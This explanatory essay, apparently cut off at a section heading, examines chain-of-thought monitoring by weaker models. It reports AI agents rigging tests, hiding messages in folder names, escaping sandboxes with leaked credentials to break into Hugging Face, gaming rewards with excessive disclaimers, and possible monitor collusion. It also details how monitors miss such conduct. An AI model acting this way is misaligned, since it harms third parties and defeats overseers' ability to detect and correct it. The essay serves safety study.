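# Using a Weaker AI Model to Monitor the Reasoning of a Stronger One

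## The proposal and the dilemma it faces

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing an AI system by reading the text it writes to itself while it works. Usually a second AI system, the monitor, reads this text and tells humans what the first system, the overseen model, appears to be planning. Researchers have mostly used the less capable of the two as the monitor. The difference in general ability between them is called the capability gap.

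Suppose a company asks a strong model to move its customer billing records to a new database overnight and get every automated test to pass. One test keeps failing. The model writes in its working notes that it cannot find the fault, that it could rewrite the test so that it always passes, and that nobody is likely to look. A weaker model, which reads these notes as they appear, flags the passage. In the morning an engineer learns from a three-line message that the strong model was planning to disable the test instead of fixing the fault. The engineer did not have to read several hundred pages of notes to find this out, and the finished code might not have shown it.

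### What the monitor reads

A language model is a very large neural network, made up of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict what comes next in text. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the early stage of this training as learning reflexes, such as outputting "you" after "Pleased to meet". After training the network on roughly an internet's worth of text, developers train it further to follow instructions. Because developers do not write the model's behavior line by line, they cannot trace odd behavior to a particular line of code.

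A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write at length before it acts or answers. This text is called its chain of thought. Developers do this training with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to a good result.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward normally depends on the final answer, so training shapes the chain of thought only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer. A model would lose reward for announcing a plan to cheat in its answer, but might lose none for announcing the same plan in its chain of thought. The chain of thought is worth reading because it can therefore contain what training has removed from the answers, sometimes stated very plainly. The paper's examples include "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the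 website instructed me to". The second is typical of a model that has obeyed instructions an attacker planted in a web page.

The field was somewhat lucky to arrive at systems that reason in something close to English. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the joint paper, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to come from networks that reasoned in long strings of numbers. Overseers would then have been able to see only the agents' behavior, not their goals or plans. There is no guarantee that the English captures all of a system's reasoning, or that systems will keep reasoning in English.

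### Why people do not do the reading themselves

The oldest version of the difficulty concerns human attention. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) describes a hypothetical agent that proposes one small step at a time, such as putting a tea bag into a cup, and a person who must approve each step before it happens. This leaves the person no time for anything else, even though the vast majority of the steps could not hurt anyone. The paper proposes measuring each step's potential harm so that only the worrying ones reach a human. But something has to do the measuring, and the paper assumes agents well below human intelligence.

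Current agents produce too much reasoning for people to read it all. If an agent writes 100,000 words of reasoning in a day, a person reading 250 words a minute needs six hours and forty minutes to read them, without pausing to check anything. A company with a thousand such agents would need a thousand readers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that agents work at superhuman speed and hand tasks to subagents, which makes real-time oversight even harder. It also notes that even where oversight is feasible, its cost can cancel out the benefit of using an autonomous agent.

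So the reader has to be a machine. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that speed and scale rule out full reliance on humans, yet asking another agent to keep watch "brings us back to the original problem." People who cannot vouch for the first agent may be no more able to vouch for the one watching it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a monitor can fail in the same ways as any other AI agent, and that its presence encourages people to trust and rely on the whole arrangement more, so a failure does wider damage than it would if they had remained suspicious.

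One reply is that the monitor need not resemble the model it monitors. It can be smaller, older, or less capable, and people may have better reason to trust such a system. Having less capable systems oversee more capable ones is an established research aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it under the name "scalable oversight" and mentions giving the weaker overseer more computing resources or having several strong systems debate one another. It also warns that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

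### Where the idea came from

The idea that less capable agents could monitor more capable ones is older than the language models that now make it practical. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a hierarchy of artificial agents in which each layer monitors a somewhat more capable layer beneath it, with humans, who are slower and less capable than the agents, in control at the top. Stuart Armstrong's chain of AIs is a similar proposal. Bostrom's illustration has one police agent for every two workers, one special-police agent for every two police, and so on. If every agent costs the same to run, the successive layers of police cost a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of what the workers cost. These fractions never add up to more than one, so the monitoring at most doubles the total cost.

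An imbalance of information and power was supposed to keep such a structure stable. The supervisors see everything and remain unseen. They can pause, delete or roll back a subordinate, test it with fake invitations to join a conspiracy, and monitor its internal monologue. Bostrom thought these advantages might make the arrangement work even though each supervisor was intellectually a little weaker than those it supervised. He still considered the question open, because very capable agents might coordinate with hardly any communication, each working out what the others would do.

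In 2014 no AI system had an internal monologue to monitor. In August 2022, in a post titled "Externalized reasoning oversight: a research direction for language model alignment", Tamera Lanham proposed making a model think out loud and using that thinking to oversee it. Reasoning models did not exist yet, but researchers had found that ordinary language models did better on logical problems when prompted to work step by step. The best result Lanham could cite on a well-known set of mathematics problems was 50.3%.

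The plan had three parts, each dependent on the one before. First, researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic (now usually called faithful), meaning roughly that it was the reasoning that produced the answer. Second, they would need models that passed these tests. One suggestion was to build networks with fewer layers, which can do less reasoning internally and have to write more of it out. Third, automated tools could scan the reasoning for deception or for the pursuit of power as a means to other ends before the model acted, and would block the action and raise an alarm if they found either. Lanham also considered training the model to reason in ways that people approve of, but warned that this could teach it to disguise its reasoning.

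The post remarks that the scanning tools could be simpler than the system they oversee, a point that matters a good deal for what followed. It is plausible as long as the text is plain, because recognizing a stated intention to deceive an engineer takes far less ability than deceiving one.

Readers of the post criticized this point in two ways. One commenter doubted that there would be a bad intention to find. Humans have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, by changing the environment for other reasons, and a powerful AI could do comparable damage without intending any harm. The overseer would then have to foresee the consequences of a complicated plan by itself. In the billing case, the overseen model might corrupt ten thousand accounts because the accounts never came up in its reasoning, and a monitor that looks for bad intentions would have nothing to report. Lanham replied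 that she was targeting one particularly pernicious failure, in which a model uses reasoning that people would reject if they saw it, and that she did not claim to cover the rest. That seems fair, but it means that a clean report would not rule out unintended harm.

The other exchange concerned the overseers. A commenter suggested using many models, some of them small, with different training and prompts, reasoning that such a varied group would find it hard to conspire if it could communicate only through readable text. Small models might watch the messages passing between large ones, because small models are less likely to seek power. The commenter acknowledged that they would also be less capable, and hoped to compensate by breaking hard questions into easy pieces or by having models argue opposite sides in front of the weak one. No experiment supported these suggestions. Still, they give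 a reason other than price to prefer a weak monitor, which is that its weakness offers some assurance that it won't seek power.

Evidence on Lanham's first condition soon appeared, and it was mixed. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a follow-up from July 2023, introduced two papers from the AI company Anthropic that proposed ways to measure how closely a written chain of thought matches the process that produced the answer. Models sometimes ignored their own reasoning, depending on the task and the model's size.

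Reasoning models arrived in late 2024 and made chain of thought, previously a prompting trick, the normal way for strong systems to work. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues published a joint paper signed by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, an unusual collaboration among competitors. The paper defines a monitor as an automated system that reads a reasoning model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. The paper calls the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile. It asks developers to measure how monitorable their models are and to weigh the result when deciding what to train and release.

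That definition doesn't require the monitor to be weak. The paper notes that earlier work mostly prompted less capable models to act as monitors, without training them specifically for the task. It suggests using monitors that are themselves reasoning models, monitors that can question the overseen model, and monitors trained against an opponent that tries to hide its misbehavior. Each of these changes should help monitors catch more, but the suggestions don't address whether an improved monitor would still report everything it caught.

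### Two questions about one monitor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether an AI set to read another's thoughts would be both smart enough to understand all the tricks the monitored AI may be using and "dumb enough that we don't need to worry" about the monitor betraying its human employers. They expect that AIs capable enough to matter would collude, and they think elaborate arrangements of several AIs mostly make the point of failure harder to see.

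A companion piece, *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. If the scientists who grow these systems cannot tell what a system is thinking, a weak AI will probably struggle too, and an AI that can tell is likely to be dangerous itself.

The first step of that argument applies very well to the numbers inside a network, since nobody can yet read most of them, but less well to a chain of thought. People can generally read a chain of thought but lack the time, so a monitor may be useful even if it has no insight that they lack. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that reasoning traces are much more readable than the rest of the network, but insist that the traces mislead and leave plenty of room for hiding things. A weak monitor runs into trouble when it can't follow the text, or when the model it oversees writes with a reader in mind.

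The two questions concern different properties of the monitor, understanding and loyalty. Understanding means that the monitor can tell from the text what the overseen model is doing. Loyalty here means only that the monitor reports what it has understood to humans. In the billing job, the overseen model might justify a harmful change with twenty pages of correct but difficult database theory. If the monitor can't follow the argument past page four and passes the change, it has failed in understanding. It might instead follow all twenty pages, see the harm and pass the change anyway, which is a failure of loyalty called collusion. Either way, the monitor tells the engineer that there is nothing to report.

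*AI 2027* contains a fictional example in which oversight fails mainly because the monitor can't understand the model it oversees. In the story's September 2027, an AI called Agent-3 oversees its successor, Agent-4, of which 300,000 copies run at about fifty times human thinking speed. Agent-4 no longer reasons in English, and its internal language is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. It has also become good at looking good to its overseer. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-3 as misaligned but not adversarially so, and its copies go on checking every line of code and reporting suspicious activity to humans. Indirect evidence eventually exposes Agent-4. Its alignment work improves when Agent-3 adds random noise to it, as if it had been putting effort into subtle sabotage, and crude probes of its internal activity repeatedly flag topics like deception. The safety team wants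 to shelve Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario shows how a monitor can be reasonably loyal and still be of limited use, though it proves nothing about real systems.

Two thresholds make the dilemma more precise. The first, *u*, is the least ability a monitor needs to follow the overseen model's reasoning. The second, *b*, is the greatest ability at which people can still rely on the monitor to report what it finds. A usable monitor exists only if *u* ≤ *b*. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect hold that *u* is above *b* for any AI worth worrying about. The commenter who favored small models was betting on the opposite, with debate and decomposition as ways to lower *u*. In reality neither threshold is sharp, since a more able monitor gets gradually better at following an argument and, perhaps,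 gradually less dependable. Still, each stronger overseen model tends to raise *u*, particularly if its reasoning becomes harder to read, while *b* stays the same unless somebody finds a way to raise it.

This all assumes that *b* exists, meaning that loyalty declines with ability, which may not be true. A model's honesty presumably depends heavily on how its developers trained it, and a small model can also report unreliably, for instance by flattering whoever reads its report. If ability and loyalty are largely independent, it makes sense to use the best monitor one can afford. If loyalty does decline with ability, a more capable monitor would miss less, but it would be harder to interpret a case where it reports nothing.

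## From reasoning text to human report, and what it costs

When a monitor seems to have missed a problem, it may have failed to recognize the problem, or it may have recognized it but did not report it. It may not have received the relevant text, or its instructions may not have covered that kind of misbehavior. It may also have flagged the problem, and a busy engineer dismissed the warning. A warning has to get through several steps before it reaches a person who can act on it, and each step takes time or money.

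### From transcript to flag

Monitors usually read a transcript of one task, which includes the instructions, the overseen model's chain of thought, its actions and their results. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three things developers can show a monitor: the actions alone, the chain of thought alone, or the full context. In the billing job, a monitor with only the actions would see the overseen model edit a test file, which engineers do every day for good reasons. If the monitor had only the chain of thought, it would read about the plan to rig the test but could not check whether the model carried it out.

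Showing the monitor the chain of thought as well as the actions costs more, because the price of running a language model rises with the amount of text it reads. A plausible excuse in the chain of thought can also mislead a monitor that would have objected to the action alone. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the "uplift", which is how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone. If the uplift shrinks, either the reasoning has become too poor to help or action-only monitoring has improved. Either way, the developer has less reason to make sacrifices to keep the reasoning readable.

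Someone also has to tell the monitor what to look for. OpenAI has its monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, attempts to get around safeguards, sabotage and destructive behavior, according to its technical report on a July 2026 security incident. The instructions must also cover what the overseen model is allowed to do, which is harder than it sounds.

Anthropic ran into the difficulty when it examined several incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It tested afterward whether a classifier that normally screens its coding agent's actions would have blocked the models' actions. The classifier would have blocked 66% of one model's actions and 55% of another's, but only 7% of a third's. The exercises asked the models to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, and the classifier's instructions told it not to block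 legitimate exercises of that kind. Anthropic suggests this may explain the low figure, since the third model's transcript looked unusually like a normal exercise.

The monitor then returns a verdict, which can be a yes or no or a numerical score. A score is more useful because people can decide afterward how much suspicion is enough. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, who tested monitors on a set of hard tasks in 2026, tried both, with scores from 0 to 100. If the threshold is 70, a transcript that scores 65 passes without further review. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches that transcript, along with every harmless one that scored between 60 and 70. A sensible way to choose a threshold is to try many on examples with known answers, then keep the best one fixed. Ivanova and colleagues tried 99 thresholds for each of the small classifiers they trained on the overseen model's internals.

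Passages that score above the threshold go to a stronger model or directly to a person, a step called escalation. The person reads the flagged passage and either closes the case or acts on it.

### Misses and false alarms

Recall is the share of real misbehavior that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall and a monitor that flags nothing has a perfect false positive rate, so neither number means much without the other. Ivanova and colleagues combine them in a score called g-mean²:

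g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

The second factor is the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both score 0. A monitor that flips a fair coin flags half the bad cases and passes half the harmless ones, so chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A strongly biased monitor can score well below that. For example, one that flags 90% of cases at random scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

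A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a high g-mean² of 0.891. Suppose a company runs it on a million transcripts, 100 of which contain real misbehavior. The monitor flags 90 of those, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Reviewers receive 10,089 transcripts, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real case. At five minutes each, reading them takes about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work for one person, who will probably start skimming well before finishing.

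Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. Misbehavior is so rare here that even a small error rate on harmless cases produces more false alarms than there are real cases. The g-mean² score does not reveal this problem. A second monitor with 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate also scores exactly 0.891, yet on the same million transcripts it would flag 99 real cases and raise 99,990 false alarms. The score suits Ivanova and colleagues, who care equally about both kinds of error in their tests. For a company monitoring ordinary traffic, much smaller differences in the false positive rate matter. The first monitor's false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% to produce only one false alarm per real case it catches.

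Recall is also much harder to measure than the false positive rate. Reviewers can count false alarms as they close them, but misses go uncounted because nobody reads the transcripts that the monitor passed. Developers therefore stage misbehavior and measure how much of it the monitor flags. This recall estimate applies to real misbehavior only to the extent that the staged misbehavior resembles it.

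### Paying for two readers

A company that cannot afford 840 hours of human reading can have a second model sort the flags first. This can also save money on the first reading.

If a large monitor costs $0.05 per transcript, reading a million transcripts costs $50,000. If a small monitor that costs $0.002 per transcript reads them all first and forwards only the most suspicious 5%, the small monitor costs $2,000 and the large one costs $2,500 to read the remaining 50,000. The total is $4,500, a saving of 91%.

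Using the two monitors together saves money but lowers recall. If the small monitor catches 80% of the misbehavior and the large one catches 95% of the misbehavior passed to it, the pair catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. Of the 100 bad transcripts, the pair finds 76, while the large monitor would have found 95 if it had read everything. The company saves $45,500 and misses 19 more cases, or about $2,400 saved per extra miss. That is probably worthwhile if the missed cases are rigged software tests, but certainly not if one of them is a break-in at another company.

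Improving the large monitor cannot fix this. Even if it were perfect, the pair would catch only 80% of the bad transcripts, because the small monitor cleared the other 20 and the large one never reads them. The small monitor in this example also sends on 49,920 harmless transcripts along with the 80 bad ones. If the large monitor wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms. Later stages can discard an earlier stage's false alarms but cannot recover the bad transcripts it missed, so the first stage should flag generously. If the small monitor sent on 20% of transcripts instead of 5%, and its recall rose to 95% as a result, the total cost would be $12,000 and the pair would catch 90 of the 100 bad transcripts.

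Anthropic has run a similar search on a far larger scale. After the break-ins came to light, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for crude signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. A person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed about 380 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

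An earlier, narrower search shows how selecting too few transcripts at the start can miss incidents. Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to gather the transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while assembling material for an outside investigator.

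Human review is also a stage with its own recall, because reviewers can dismiss correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for faulty training tasks, which a model can cheat on or cannot solve honestly. In some cases, the monitors correctly flagged a task but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the task stayed in training longer than it should have. If reviewers dismissed one in ten correct flags, the 76% in the example above would fall to about 68%.

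### Classifiers that cost almost nothing

Programs much simpler than a language model can also do the first reading, by scoring the text. Ivanova and colleagues compared several of them with monitors built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model.

The simplest program, known as TF-IDF, counts the words in the chain of thought and gives extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere. A standard statistical formula, fitted to labeled examples, turns the counts into a score. The other programs were probes, small classifiers that read the overseen model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it writes. Probes require access to that model's internals, which outsiders seldom have. Once trained, either kind of classifier costs a tiny fraction as much to run as a language model.

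One of the nine tasks was to predict, from an unfinished chain of thought, whether the open model Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning. This is hard because Qwen often states an answer and then checks it again, in one case thirteen times. To label each example, the researchers had Qwen continue from the same point 50 times and kept only the cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. They also balanced the examples by length, so that a classifier could not succeed by guessing that long texts are nearly finished. They trained the classifiers on non-mathematical material and tested them on math puzzles to see whether the training carried over.

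All the probes scored above 0.90 on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance. They nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end, and one version answered yes in every case, although the right answer was no in half of them. Several rewrites of the instructions did not remove the bias.

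Across the seven main tasks, every kind of simple classifier beat the GPT-5.2 monitors on average when the test material differed from the training material. Over all nine tasks, a simple classifier came first in six. The language model was competitive on some of the others. On one task, spotting reasoning that leads to an answer the model rarely gives, nearly every method performed close to chance.

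These results do not show that word counts make better monitors than language models. Ivanova and colleagues chose tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor fell short, to encourage better tools, and they tried only that model at medium effort. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, a conference paper with five such tasks, notes that on existing tests of monitoring, running a language model over the chain of thought is often enough. Predicting when a model will stop thinking is also very different from detecting sabotage. The simple classifiers did better after training on labeled examples of what they were looking for, and no such examples exist for a new kind of misbehavior.

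Still, for a first stage, a company with plenty of past cases may do better with a classifier that costs almost nothing than with a small language model at $0.002 per transcript. GPT-5.2 was much more capable than the models whose reasoning it read, so its failures on these tasks were not caused by being the weaker model.

### Before the action or after it

Everything described so far could happen days after the event, which is sometimes soon enough. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026), which describes practice at Google DeepMind, bases the timing of review on the harm an action could do. For low-risk, reversible actions, delayed review is enough if somebody fixes the problem quickly. Actions with severe consequences, such as a major cyberattack, need a monitor that can block them before they happen.

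Blocking slows the task because the overseen model has to wait for the monitor. If an agent takes 400 actions in a task and the monitor needs three seconds for each, monitoring adds twenty minutes. A two-stage design helps here too, since only suspicious actions wait for the slower second stage.

False alarms do more damage than the waiting. A monitor that judges each action separately has 400 chances to be wrong in a 400-action task. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per action, about a third of harmless tasks (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33) would stop at least once. At 1% per action, 98% of them would. If a person has to clear every stop, an agent running overnight will often sit idle for most of the night. With the same error rates, a delayed review would only give the reviewer more to read in the morning.

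This gives companies a strong incentive to leave their most sensitive monitors off where models behave most suspiciously. Anthropic's classifiers for catching misuse in hacking would have blocked three of the break-ins, and flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. But Anthropic does not run them during cybersecurity tests, because those tests consist largely of hacking and the classifiers would flag nearly all of it.

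### What the companies run

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all described their monitoring in public, though in uneven detail.

Shah and Flynn name three quantities that Google DeepMind tracks: coverage (the share of traffic that a monitor reads), recall, and time to response. The company has built a prototype that reviews the work of coding agents after the fact and escalates its findings to people. By June 2026, the prototype had analyzed a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events happened because the agent had misunderstood its instructions or been too eager to reach the user's goal, not because of hostile intent. Google DeepMind used what it learned to build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark, which lets staff respond as problems arise, such as when the agent accidentally deletes data. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026)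 write that the company's safety researchers now focus more on getting their work into production.

Anthropic reads most internal use of its strongest agents after the fact. One part of this system uses Claude Opus 4.8 as a first stage and a second-stage filter to reduce the number of flags. When Anthropic tried it on three of the break-ins, it would have flagged two and missed the third, because the monitor concluded from the chain of thought that the whole environment was a simulation. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has also run a live classifier on its own tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training and modified it so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

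Before that summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts afterward. When outside organizations test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously, and to tell the monitor what the test permits.

It is difficult to say which company does this best. Davies and Bearman compared the public disclosures of all three through mid-October 2026 and found that each reported the uplift from reading the chain of thought, but gave only partial information on how much misbehavior got past its monitors. The companies use different tests, measures and setups, many of them private, so outsiders can't compare their figures directly. Recall figures also exclude traffic that no monitor reads. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehavior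 in the traffic it reads, but half of all misbehavior occurs in traffic it doesn't read, the company catches 45%.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI learned this in July 2026, in what Davies and Bearman call arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model. The tests ran in sandboxes, isolated computers without internet access. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for another way. They could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which supplies software packages. Agents in training runs had discovered in May that they could leave notes for one another in it, and had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through it. By late June, agents had administrator access.

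OpenAI took the service down in early July after an outage, rebuilt it and resumed testing. The agents got back onto the internet within about a day and set up a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. They guessed that the answers to their tasks might be on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and found 14 working user credentials left exposed online. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

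The agents were fairly candid about all this in their chains of thought. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then carried on once another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A monitor would not have needed much ability to flag these passages for review.

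OpenAI had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring and applied it to many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not to these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That is probably true, given how plainly the agents wrote, though the claim is slightly weaker than it sounds. It concerns the system OpenAI was running after the incident. By then, its researchers had used what they learned from investigating it to improve the monitor's recall for this sort of behavior, at least in their reviews of past runs, and known behavior is easier to catch. Davies and Bearman add that such a safeguard works only as long as the chain of thought remains monitorable, and developers' own reports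 suggest that keeping it monitorable is getting harder.

A page to the security team might not have stopped the run either. People had already received warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a conventional security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking tests and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

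### What happens after the alarm

Yudkowsky and Soares raise an objection that fits this episode uncomfortably well. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they ask what anyone would do after catching an AI having dangerous thoughts. The engineers could train the model until the detector stops flagging such thoughts, but the easiest lesson for the model to learn is to hide them. They could in principle repair whatever produces the thoughts, but nobody understands these systems well enough to remove the deceptive part. Or everyone could stop, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect. In their view, people can learn from an alarm that the model's preferences differ from theirs, but the alarm doesn't help them make a model that wants good things.

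The worry about training is realistic. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which it works hard to avoid because of this worry.

But an alarm can be useful without offering a cure. When a live classifier blocks an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox, it protects third parties for the moment, whatever the agent's goal. An alarm can also prompt developers to stop or reverse training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habit formed, and changed the tasks that had taught it. Yudkowsky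 and Soares pass over this option. The engineers could identify the tasks that had encouraged the habit, so they did not need to find it inside the network.

An alarm can also delay a release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. But in September it released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than its predecessors'. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that bad publicity alone may not be enough to make a company preserve monitorability.

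Yudkowsky and Soares concede that reading an AI's thoughts is helpful, but their deeper complaint that none of this gives a model the right goals still stands. Their practical objection concerns whether people will stop when they should, and a company can do something about that in advance. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to shut down tests automatically when nobody answers the page. The June 27 run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas the new rule would have required staff to show that the alert was false before continuing.

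## What the chain of thought shows and what it leaves out

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote in their chains of thought that they were attacking another company with a leaked credential. OpenAI's alerts will keep working only as long as models continue to write such things down. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why models do. The first is necessity, meaning that a model can't complete hard tasks without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, meaning that a model tends to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks where it doesn't need to. Necessity is much more dependable than propensity.

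### Why hard tasks leave a written record

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer passes information from the first layer to the last. A late layer can use the results of earlier ones, but its own result can get back to them only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the first layer as input. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, like the paper a person uses for long multiplication.

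If a network has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning, it can do at most 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. A plan that takes 5,000 successive steps must therefore pass through the text about 50 times. Real layers do not correspond neatly to steps, but a long enough chain of reasoning still has to pass through the text.

This argument does not guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model's tokens could in principle have private meanings. But the model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it learned to reason, and it still mostly uses words the way people do. Its intentions also often appear explicitly in the reasoning, since normal training does not reward hiding them there. According to Korbak and colleagues, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch more misbehavior than one that watches only the model's actions.

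A chain of thought that states the model's plan is a great help to a weak monitor. Understanding "I could rewrite this test so that it always passes" takes much less programming skill than working out from the finished code that the rewritten test can never fail.

Shah and Farquhar thought many researchers were too ready to dismiss the chain of thought because tests kept finding it unfaithful. They accept that it is often unfaithful, but mostly on easy tasks, where the model does not need it to get the right answer. Many of the most worrying kinds of misbehavior would take a lot of reasoning, so the chain of thought should be informative in those cases.

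Schulz (2025) uses the same idea to outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer first shows that the model has no dangerous capabilities when it cannot write a chain of thought, and then that monitoring can detect any it gains by writing one. If both parts hold, the model either cannot do serious harm or leaves evidence of it.

However, some serious harm may take very little thought. Sabotaging a project for weeks without getting caught probably requires careful planning, but deleting a customer database takes one command. Korbak and colleagues leave open how many of the worst harms need difficult reasoning. They also point out that a hard task guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the chain of thought. In the billing job, the overseen model might need to write twenty pages to plan the move to the new database, but decide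 to keep quiet about the broken test without writing anything.

### Five conditions

Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring to work. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. It must be in readable human language, and it must be faithful. The monitor must catch the harmful behavior, and reading the chain of thought must improve on watching the actions alone. If an early condition fails, the later ones hardly matter. Davies and Bearman do not claim the list is complete, but every failure they found in the research literature violates at least one of the five conditions.

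Whether a monitor catches harmful behavior depends partly on its own ability. The last condition is the uplift that developers already report, and the other three concern the chain of thought itself. A developer can lose any of those three by changing how it builds or trains the overseen model, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Reasoning inside the network

A model that can reason at length without writing doesn't need a chain of thought. Researchers have built experimental models that do some or all of their reasoning in strings of numbers inside the network. Davies and Bearman know of no leading model confirmed to work this way, but they see a commercial incentive to build one, because putting every thought into words is slow and may limit the model.

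Some designs fall in between. A "looped" transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer network looped five times, it could do 500 steps between tokens, and the 5,000-step plan would pass through the text about ten times instead of 50. Press reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped model still produces a chain of thought, so its users might not notice the difference. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to show qualified outsiders the relevant details of a model's architecture as well as its raw reasoning.

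Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues for measuring the problem. Developers would report a model's "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation it can do without an interpretable intermediate step, which can be calculated from the model's design. In the example above, this would be 100 for the ordinary network and 500 for the looped one.

Another way is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning and see what it can still do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this with Astra on competition mathematics. The institute measured the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a problem can take a person before the model's success rate falls to half. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have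 seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

A model that can solve competition problems without writing out its reasoning may still need to write out a plan to deceive somebody. Still, the nearly ninefold increase between two successive models is a problem for Schulz's safety case, because the more a model can do without writing, the harder it is to establish the first part of the case. OpenAI says that it has no current plans to let customers switch the reasoning off, but Astra quite often produces an empty or nearly empty chain of thought on its own, which leaves the monitor with little or nothing to read.

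### Drift away from English

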